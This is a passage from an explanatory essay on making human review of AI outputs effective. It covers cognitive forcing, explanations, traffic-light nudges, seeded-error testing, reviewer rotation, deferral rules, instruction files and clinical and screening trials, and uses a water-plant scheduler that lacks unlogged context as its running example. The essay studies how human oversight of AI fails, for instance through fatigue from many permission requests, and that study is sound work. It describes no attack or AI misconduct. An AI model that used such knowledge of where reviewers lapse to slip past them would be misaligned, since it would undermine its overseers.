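To separate the three losses, researchers would need to follow at least three groups for several years: people who keep doing the work, experienced people who switch to reviewing, and newcomers who start as reviewers. Ideally they would assign people or sites at random. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person works under both conditions in turn. That design would suit a test of habits, but not a test of newcomers, because those who spent a year doing the work first would bring that experience to reviewing.

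Researchers would need to test each group regularly on the same cases, without AI, using assessors who did not know who had been using it. To test current local knowledge separately, they could ask the people running the plant what had changed in the past month that was not in the log, then check how much of it the reviewers knew and whether they spotted plans that ignored it. They would also have to record workload, time spent on each case and staff turnover, and have some reviewers go back to doing the work themselves to see how quickly their skill returned.

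The choice of outcome also matters, because a study that counted only how often doctors found something could not settle whether AI draws their attention away from dangerous growths. In the Japanese study, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in the equally large group examined with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura's team responds in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged 2 cm across and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation.

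Such a study would need about 3,400 procedures in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 25%, even before allowing for differences between doctors. The Polish study had 795 and 648. Researchers would also need to start before the organisation handed over all the work, because afterwards no operators would be left for comparison.

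## Ways to make the review itself more effective

In the four-factor calculation for the overhaul plan, a reviewer has to know the missing fact, think of it, pay attention and be able to act. Most designs that researchers have tested improve attention or make people think harder before they agree, but few give reviewers knowledge they lack.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The best-known experiment on cognitive forcing with AI advice used photographs of meals. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave good suggestions for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, which was plainly visible on the plate.

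Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they saw it only if they clicked a button.

| How people worked | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
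| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who repeated the AI's wrong choice from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse with forcing than with no AI. Forcing also made no significant difference to accuracy across all meals. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion at once. Forcing had apparently made them a little more sceptical of good advice too.

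People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an employer who picks the review screen staff prefer may choose badly. The benefit of forcing was also larger among people who enjoy hard thinking, whose share of fully correct answers on meals the AI got wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

These participants were paid online workers using a simulated system. But in the later heart-sound trial, doctors who recorded a judgement first did no better once the AI began to fail, and may have done worse. This is possibly because a person can look at the plate again and see the rice, whereas a doctor who replays a faint murmur may be no surer than before.

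Forcing could still help with missing context, because it may bring a fact to mind. Writing a full maintenance schedule before reading the AI's would mean doing the whole job, but a reviewer at the water plant could spend two minutes noting which pump should carry the load and what might go wrong with it. A former crew member who had to name the backup pump might well remember the storm, though the exercise wouldn't help a reviewer who had never heard of it. If it raised the former crew member's chance of remembering the storm from 50% to 70%, the chance of catching the error would rise from 22% to 30%.

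Mitchell and colleagues suggest a less demanding variant for high-stakes moments, a prompt such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For the overhaul plan, an honest answer would be that approval assumes the backup works. The risk is that after several plans, reviewers will paste in their previous answer.

### The order in which advice appears

Even experienced doctors defer to an AI more when they see its opinion first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than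 experienced doctors did. But both laypeople and physicians deferred more when the AI gave its recommendation before they had formed their own view, and seeing the AI's explanation first had a particularly strong effect on physicians.

This study and the heart-sound trial make the case for judging first plausible but do not settle it. They measured different things, and a doctor can defer less to an AI without becoming more accurate, for instance by sticking to a wrong first impression.

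Having reviewers form an opinion before they see the AI's output adds little work when they would examine the case anyway, as a doctor does with a patient's skin. It adds far more when that output is their only contact with the case. An office reviewer who must form an opinion about the pumps before opening the plan needs something else to look at, such as the log, and the log lists the backup as sound.

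### Why explanations often fail

An explanation ought to help a reviewer notice bad reasoning, but only if the reviewer makes the effort to examine it. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom do this for each recommendation. Instead, they form a general impression of the system's competence, and the presence of an explanation improves that impression whatever the explanation contains.

In some experiments reviewed in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), explanations led people to trust an algorithm's wrong recommendations more. In one, this happened even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Another study found that people became worse at detecting and correcting a model's errors when they could see how it worked.

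In the Columbia study, explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, explanations help laypeople on average when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34). With an AI that is right 95% of the time, explanations would raise their overall accuracy by about 11 points but still make them much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Explanations could therefore suit an organisation that wants better decisions overall but not one that wants an independent check on the AI.

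The most favourable evidence comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately when the AI explained its predictions than when it gave predictions alone (p = 0.013). The gain did not depend on their experience. However, it could arise because explanations persuade doctors to accept more of the AI's right answers, so it does not establish that they catch more of the wrong ones.

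Orson Xu, who led the Columbia study, thinks an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while someone with less experience may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. For the overhaul plan, the AI could truthfully explain that the backup has enough capacity and that the log lists it as sound. An office reviewer would find the reasoning valid and approve the plan. A former crew member might pause at the word "backup". The explanation would help that reviewer by mentioning the pump, almost regardless of how good the argument was.

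### A warning light for doubtful answers

Some designs flag the answers that the reviewer should doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly divided 72 physicians with AI training into two groups and gave them six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

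One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also received a nudge, a cue that influences people's choices without restricting them. The nudge showed them ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to set realistic expectations, and a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour for each case. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

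Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the nudged group 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). In the team's earlier trial with doctors in Pakistan, similar errors had lowered scores by about 14 points, so the nudge may recover roughly half of that loss. This comparison is loose because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the confidence interval includes gains too small to matter.

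The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, but the traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since the benchmark figure is the same for a sound recommendation and a dangerous one. If so, the physicians benefited from an automatic check that helped them see where to focus their attention. Such a check requires only a few more queries to AI models. Where its ratings are good enough, an organisation could also have the AI redo low-rated answers before any person sees them.

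The light would probably be green for the overhaul plan, because all three models would be given the same log. A reviewer who vaguely remembered something about the storm might then decide it couldn't have been important.

### Seeded errors and what they measure

An organisation rarely knows how many errors its reviewers miss, because a missed error looks like a correct output. One way to find out is to seed the work with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have used this method the longest. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced Threat Image Projection, software that inserts images of guns and other threats into X-rays of passengers' bags and records how screeners respond. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent as well as test them.

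Threat image projection currently adds a fictional item to 1–4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

Besides measuring performance, the extra targets make threats less rare, which should lower the threshold at which people raise an alarm. Take the signal detection example with *d′* = 2 and equal costs, and suppose seeds raise the share of wrong outputs from 2% to 5%. The best threshold falls from 2.95 to 2.47. The ideal reviewer then catches 32% of errors instead of 17%, but also flags about 0.7% of correct outputs instead of 0.2%. This assumes the reviewer minds missing a seed as much as missing a real error.

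Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected images of prohibited items that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at finding the projected items had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items, 79% on average, than of the projected ones. In earlier research, screeners had judged about a third of projected images to look unrealistic. A score on seeded errors is therefore more useful for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real errors get through.

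Small numbers make the estimate worse. Suppose the water plant plants 20 errors in its AI's plans over a year and the reviewers catch 14. The estimated catch rate is 14/20, or 70%. A standard 95% interval for a proportion *p* based on *n* trials (Wilson's method) is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If reviewers catch 14 out of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 48% to 85%, so they may be missing anywhere from about half of such errors to one in seven. If they catch 140 out of 200, the interval narrows to 63% to 76%.

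Judging individual reviewers takes even more seeds. A test's reliability is the share of the differences in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. A common recommendation is a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. The airport's screeners needed an average of 214 projected images each to reach that level. A reviewer who checks 50 plans a year, with seeds in 3% of them, would need more than 140 years to see that many. The plant could reasonably use seeds to assess its review process as a whole, but it should not discipline anyone for missing two.

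Even a precise estimate applies only to the kinds of error that the organisation planted. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items that represent the threats screeners have to find. If all 20 planted errors at the water plant were wrong totals and double-booked technicians, the organisation could not tell from a score of 70% whether reviewers would notice a plan that relies on a broken pump.

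To seed a missing-context error, someone has to find a true fact about the plant that is not in the records and insert a plan that ignores it. The pump crew could supply such facts. If reviewers caught four of 20 such errors, the estimated catch rate would be 20%, with an interval from 8% to 42%. The plant would learn far more about its main risk from even that rough figure than from the score on wrong totals. But it can use each fact only once, and should enter it in the log as soon as the test is over. The method also misses whatever the crew did not think to mention, and it stops working when no crew is left to ask.

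Seeding has other drawbacks. The organisation must make sure that planted errors that reviewers miss never take effect. Airport screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fictional item, which is one reason airports still need covert tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that records of missed seeds are a form of workplace surveillance that managers could reuse in performance reviews. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team, which would reduce that risk.

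### Breaks, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose many further measures that employers and developers could take. They drew these from earlier research and have not tested them as a package. They argue for using several together because many, such as breaks and rotas, do not depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time. Under a rota, reviewers stop work at a set time, even if they are too tired to notice that they have stopped reading.

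| Measure | What it could improve | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks and shared shifts | Attention | More staff |
| Showing related actions as one batch | Attention | The agent does more before anyone looks |
| Tracking review times and override rates | Attention | Surveillance, and people who wait before clicking so as to look careful |
| Regular work without AI | Knowledge and skill | Slower work, sometimes of lower quality |
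| Keeping reviewers apart from those who gain by approval | Power to act | May exclude the people who know the work best |
| Rewarding careful review instead of volume | Attention and power to act | Fewer outputs per day |

Frequent breaks may help reviewers less than one might expect. The EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) compared screeners who worked for an hour in a laboratory with others who took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and found no difference in performance. In a four-month airport study with sessions of up to an hour, screeners' detection rate fell over time only when they had many images to analyse per minute. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

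Anthropic's coding testers, by contrast, became much less careful after 50 or more permission requests. Both results are consistent with the idea that the pace and number of decisions matter more than the time spent reviewing. If so, an employer might gain more by halving the number of approvals than by adding a break. But the screeners were trained professionals who knew the system was testing them, so office reviewers may tire sooner.

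Rotating reviewers can help or harm, depending on where they go. Coney recommends rotating AI reviews among teams, naming a "skeptic" each week to look for verification errors, and sometimes bringing in outside experts, who lack the familiarity that leads to complacency. They may well spot a bad loan calculation that the regular team no longer notices. But outside experts, like reviewers new from another plant, are unlikely to know about the storm.

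Rotating reviewers between the review office and the pump house could improve both their attention and their knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, mainly to preserve their skill. If they do it at the plant whose plans they review, they also hear what is happening there. If two days a month there raised the chance that a reviewer knows about the backup from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of catching the problem would rise from 22% to 32%. This would take about a tenth of the reviewer's working time.

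Separating reviewers from people who benefit from approval involves a similar trade-off. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing overhauls by June should not make the final decision on whether an overhaul can start. The crew doing the work also has an interest, since its members may want the overtime or dread the job, but they know the most about the pumps. The plant could ask the crew for facts and have someone else decide.

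Speed targets can undo these improvements. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, told American Banker that employees with an incentive to rush will probably defer to the AI. Patrick Hall of George Washington University described the opposite problem, using a hypothetical case in which an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours checking them. A firm that counts only the three minutes will think it has saved a lot of labour and be tempted to cut the 11 hours of checking.

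### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it should have to write a report that justifies the choice and gives evidence that people can oversee the system in the way the agency plans. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

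Developers would first test the oversight arrangement on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. If the tests did not show that people could perform the oversight, the agency could not count it as a safeguard.

This is a sensible default for errors that a laboratory can reproduce. But laypeople on the internet know nothing about the backup pump, and practitioners can't use what they know about their own plant in a laboratory exercise about a fictional one. A review process could fail such a test and still work well at a plant full of former operators. It could also pass by catching wrong totals, then miss every plan that relies on a broken pump. The test would have to use the plant's own reviewers and include missing-context errors, and the plant would have to repeat it every year or two as former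 operators leave.

Green also argues that overrides cannot make up for considerations an algorithm ignores, and that an agency should either add those considerations to the algorithm or stop using it. That is right for a factor that matters in every case, such as a defendant's age or a pump's capacity. It works less well for one-off facts, because an agency cannot add a database field for every storm. Green distrusts overrides because people give too much weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises, but most of his evidence concerns risk scores. Allegheny County's call screeners, who often corrected wrong scores, are a partial counterexample.

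Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts much of Green's case and asks how to design institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) borrows from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and the separation of powers protect people from incompetent or corrupt officials. Laux proposes six principles: written justification, limited terms for auditors, group decisions, limits on each institution's power, legal accountability, and transparency. He aims to make oversight trustworthy by not taking any overseer's ability or motives for granted.

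The principles can conflict. Replacing auditors regularly makes it harder for a company to win them over, but each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch. Laux suggests some rotation, with a minimum standard of competence. The conflict is sharper when reviewers need unwritten knowledge, which takes longer to acquire than an auditing qualification and isn't covered by any certificate.

Laux notes that groups can cancel out their members' errors but can also amplify them, so the voting rule matters. Majority voting works poorly when reviewers may lack context. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 22% chance of catching the bad plan. There is only about a 12% chance that at least two will catch it, which is worse than one reviewer alone. If any one of them can halt the plan until someone has tested the pump, the chance of catching it rises to about 52%. Real reviewers are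 not independent, though a technician, an electrician and a customer-service clerk are closer to independent than three people from the same office. Letting any reviewer halt a plan would also stop more sound plans, which is acceptable if testing a pump takes an hour but much less so if each halt lasts a week.

Laux thought that reading a duty to test overseers' effectiveness into the draft AI Act of 2023 would go too far. He and Hannah Ruschemeier later argued that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. They also point out that a regulator would struggle to prove that the bias had affected a particular decision, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. Seeded errors partly solve that problem, since the right answer is known in advance.

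### Blame without control

A weak review process can still serve an organisation by supplying someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who built or bought it.

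Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a headline. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but chose not to shut down the reactor.

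Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have checked more carefully, but they had not decided to use such a system.

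A reviewer at the water plant could easily end up in this position. The plant's management chose a scheduler that works only from the log, moved the pump crew elsewhere and allowed four minutes per plan. When the town loses its water, the reviewer's name will be on record beside "approved". Punishing the reviewer might make colleagues read more carefully, but that alone would catch few more errors of this kind. It would also give them a reason to reject sound plans to protect themselves.

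Reviewers can still be at fault under Elish's argument. In one experiment, some managers who thought of an AI as an employee took less responsibility for its work and caught fewer errors. Laux suggests considering legal liability for overseers who fail intentionally or through negligence, as doctors already face. Whether that is fair depends on what the overseer could have known. A reviewer who never opened the electrician's invoice attached to the plan was careless. But if the plan came with no invoice and nobody had mentioned the storm, the fault lies with whoever decided that the reviewer's signature was enough.

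## Ways to bring human knowledge in before the review

The pump crew at the water plant could have told the AI about the backup pump before it made the plan. The AI might then have arranged a temporary pump, and no reviewer would have had to remember the storm. People can also outline the plan, answer the AI's questions or do part of the work themselves.

### Writing it down for the AI

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the log. Software teams go further and write plain-text instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads when it works on a project. These files list the commands to run, the conventions to follow and the folders to leave alone. A file for the maintenance planner might include the line "Don't count on the backup pump until someone has run it under full load."

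Suppose operators write down 60% of the facts that matter, and 80% of those notes are still correct when the AI needs them. Of every 100 plans that would have failed for lack of context, the AI gets 48 right from the start. Reviewers who catch 22% of the other 52 stop about 11, so 41 bad plans get through, compared with 78 if there were no notes. This estimate is probably a little generous, because reviewers may also seldom think of the facts that nobody thought to write down.

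Notes can also do harm when they go out of date. If an electrician repairs the backup, the AI will hire pumps that the plant doesn't need until someone deletes the warning. Someone therefore has to check the notes, and software teams often don't. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 proposed changes that touched instruction files in 2,246 popular software projects. Only 792 (28%) drew a comment that evaluated the instructions. In 69% of cases, the change also included other files, usually including code, and reviewers often discussed the code and ignored the instructions.

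About 25% of human reviewers' comments pointed out something missing from the file, compared with 5% of AI reviewers' comments. Formatting or structure was the subject of 19% of AI comments and 3% of human ones. Human reviewers also noticed outdated rules. One maintainer wrote that a problem mentioned in the file "shouldn't happen anymore" because the project had changed its tools. Another pointed out that the file mentioned a folder the project did not have.

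The researchers then gave 446 of the changes to three AI reviewers and compared the reviewers' comments with 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Codex raised 1.3% of those concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together, the three raised 6.9%. When all three missed a concern and its outcome was recorded, the person who had proposed the change had acted on it 71% of the time.

Yang and colleagues' claim that missing context cannot explain this result seems too strong. They point out that each AI reviewer had the project's full set of files, but they had trimmed the project's history and switched off web access to stop the AI from finding the answers. They also write that the missed concerns need background knowledge that developers usually keep in their heads. Without that knowledge, the files are much like the pump log. The measure is also strict, since a second human reviewer might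 repeat only some of the first one's concerns. On one benchmark of ordinary code review, single AI tools recovered 20–32% of the concerns. The water plant could reasonably let an AI tidy the crew's notes, but someone from the crew should confirm that the notes are true.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more structured kind of note. They argue that people leave most of what they know unwritten because writing it down takes more effort than it seems to be worth. In their scheme, an AI would draft "Knowledge Objects" from the traces that people and AI systems leave when they work together, and people would confirm, correct or reject the drafts. Each object has a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and limits, and a record of who has checked it. In the backup pump example, the claim would be that the pump cuts out under full load, and the evidence would be two failed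 starts since the storm. The scope would be "until repaired", and the record would give a technician's name and a date.

The date and scope would help with stale notes, because a reader could see that nobody had confirmed the fault since June. Liu and colleagues also answer the complaint that human checking would slow everything down. One senior engineer checks a claim once, and 99 other developers can then rely on it.

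Their paper is an argument and reports no test of the idea. The approach suits what Collins called relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but haven't, and works less well for other tacit knowledge. A note that says "stop if the pump sounds laboured" is little use to someone who has never heard a laboured pump. Another note could record that the mayor complained about the last interruption, but not how she will react to the next one. A crew that repairs pumps by hand and talks over lunch leaves few records for an AI to draft from.

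### Letting people who know the site set the plan

A person who helps plan the work can supply a fact without first writing down everything else they know. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

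In the same analysis, people who knew the field of their task did better. The model rated each user's expertise at the task from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. Novices reached "verified success", which required evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

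These figures may exaggerate the value of expertise. The model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user whose session happened to go well could look more expert. The researchers compared sessions with similar work, value and subject matter but couldn't see whether anyone later used the results.

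Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the field seems enough for most purposes. But a pump engineer from another city may have more than a working grasp and still have never heard of the storm. For the overhaul, the plant may need a technician from the crew more than the best engineer. The technician could write a one-sentence brief that says to keep the town supplied without relying on the backup.

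People can still leave important choices to the AI because those choices may look like details of execution. A manager who asks for "an overhaul by June at the lowest cost" sets the goal but leaves the AI to choose which pump carries the load. The 50 analysts similarly let an agent choose their measures and methods. A good brief would therefore also state what the plan may depend on, including which equipment, suppliers and staff.

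### Passing cases on and asking questions

Under a deferral rule, the AI decides most cases and passes on those where a person's expected loss is lower. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the chance that its own decision is wrong, *q* the chance that a person's decision would be wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of the person's time. The AI should pass the case on when

*pL* > *qL* + *c*, which is the same as *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*.

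Suppose a failed overhaul costs $200,000, an operator who looks into the plan properly would be wrong 0.2% of the time, and the operator's time costs $1,000. The threshold is then 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7%. If the AI estimates its chance of error at 0.5%, its expected loss is $1,000 for deciding alone and $1,400 for passing the case on, so it keeps the case. The formula is sound, but the AI's estimate is too low. Someone who knew about the backup might put the chance of failure at 60%, for an expected loss of $120,000.

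Better-calibrated AI would not solve this. A system is well calibrated if events it rates as 0.5% likely happen 0.5% of the time. Language models have often fallen short of that standard. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which ranges that models gave with 99% confidence contained the right answer only 65% of the time, though newer models may well do better. But suppose that exactly 0.5% of plans that look like this one in the log go wrong. The AI's estimate is then exactly right given the information in the log, and the overhaul is one of the 0.5%. When the log lacks the context that would reveal a problem, the plan looks like any other, so the AI's confidence stays high.

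The plant could instead use triggers that don't depend on the AI's confidence. It might refer to a human every plan that takes the main pump out of service or relies on equipment nobody has run under load in the past three months. The AI can check both conditions against the log without any information about the storm.

Asking a person a question takes less of their time than handing them the whole case. Yang and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer should first search a project's history and discussions, then interview the maintainer about the judgements it cannot make. The water-plant AI could ask a useful question without suspecting a fault, if it noticed that its plan depends on the backup and that the log entry calling it "sound" is months old. It could ask the shift technician when the backup last ran under full load and how it behaved.

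If answering takes $20 of the technician's time, the question pays for itself if it prevents a $200,000 failure more than once in 10,000 times. Hundreds of questions would pass that test, and a crew that received them all would soon answer by reflex, as users of coding agents do with permission requests. The AI should probably ask about only the two or three things the plan depends on most. It also has to ask the right person, since someone in the review office might look up the pump in the log and reply that it is sound.

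### Sorting cases for human attention

An organisation can also use AI to decide how much human attention each case gets. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares this with AI-supported screening in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. The AI analysed each mammogram and sent low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. It also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

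Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, epocrates reports. Some cancers are found between screenings, often because the first screening missed them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) puts the rate of these cancers at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial aimed to show that the AI arrangement was no worse, and it did. Radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

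A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what happens when AI clears women on its own. The arrangement also suits a task where much of the evidence is in an image that both the AI and the radiologist can see. At the water plant, an AI that sorted plans by apparent risk would put the overhaul in the low-risk pile, for the same reason it would not defer it. Sorting plans by how much harm a failure could do works better. Any plan that could cut off the town's water would then go to two people, at least one of them from the pump crew.

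### Having the AI check the person

A person can also do the work while the AI checks it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The officers examined patients and typed notes. In the AI group, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal.

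Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box with a prompt to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Through her stethoscope she heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The tool flagged the heart rate from the notes, but a person had to examine the boy to hear the whoosh.

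A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations and more often approved of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used the AI. Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports the 23% as a decrease in failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

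People who do the work can still accept bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations from an earlier period of AI use in 16 Kenyan clinics. The AI made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the clinician's final notes. However, in 118 consultations the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version.

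A Nigerian study is a reason to be careful with the panel's favourable verdict. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two clinics drafted a care plan for each of 660 patients, read an AI's feedback and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined the same patient and later rated both versions without being told which one the AI had influenced. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the AI had helped them provide better care, but the physicians saw little or no improvement.

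Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 selected patients but, like the Nairobi panel, they worked only from written records. By their ratings, the AI's feedback lowered the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients put the fall at less than four points, which could be chance. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have better understood the long-term risks of high blood pressure. Or the physicians on site may have known from talking to a patient that a more aggressive treatment would not work. If the second explanation is right, the academics were approving changes that looked much less useful to someone who had met the patient.

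At the water plant, the crew would draft the overhaul plan, and the AI would look for double bookings, missing parts and forgotten steps. The crew wouldn't need to explain about the backup, because they would never have planned to use it. But this saves little labour. In Nairobi, the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without the AI. That might satisfy a plant that wanted fewer mistakes, but not one that had bought the AI to replace the crew.

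### Reversible steps and work left to people

When nobody can be sure what the AI doesn't know, an organisation can limit the damage its mistakes can do. The water plant could let the AI draft rotas, book provisional dates and order returnable parts, but require someone on site to authorise anything hard to undo. The plant could also split the overhaul into steps. Before anyone opens the main pump, the backup would supply the town for two hours while the main pump stays ready to restart. If the backup cuts out, the operator restarts the main pump, and residents notice only a brief drop in pressure.

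Deciding what is reversible can take unwritten knowledge. For example, the crew may know that the main pump is hard to restart when hot. A benefits office can restore a payment that an AI stopped by mistake, but not the flat the claimant lost in the meantime. Reversible decisions can also add up to an irreversible one. The plant can easily bring one technician back from other duties after a month, but it may not be able to rebuild a crew after five years.

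An organisation might therefore decide to leave some work with people from the start. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, offer a procedure for making that choice, developed at the bank Santander's AI lab. A role has to pass five tests, or "gates", before the organisation automates it. The first asks whether automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The others cover tacit knowledge, resilience, regulation and public trust. The tacit-knowledge score is

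0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *IR* + 0.3 × *CM*

where *κ* is how far people can put the role's knowledge into written form, *IR* is how hard it would be to reverse the loss of that knowledge, and *CM* is how critical the role is. Each runs from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.70 or more, a person keeps the role.

Suppose the plant's managers rate the crew's planning work 0.8 for irreversibility and 0.9 for criticality. If they think half of the crew's knowledge could be written down, the score is 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.27 = 0.71, and the crew keeps the work. If they think 60% could, the score is 0.67, and the role passes this gate. The outcome therefore depends on the managers' guess about how much of the crew's knowledge could be written down, and managers who have never worked in the pump house are badly placed to make that guess.

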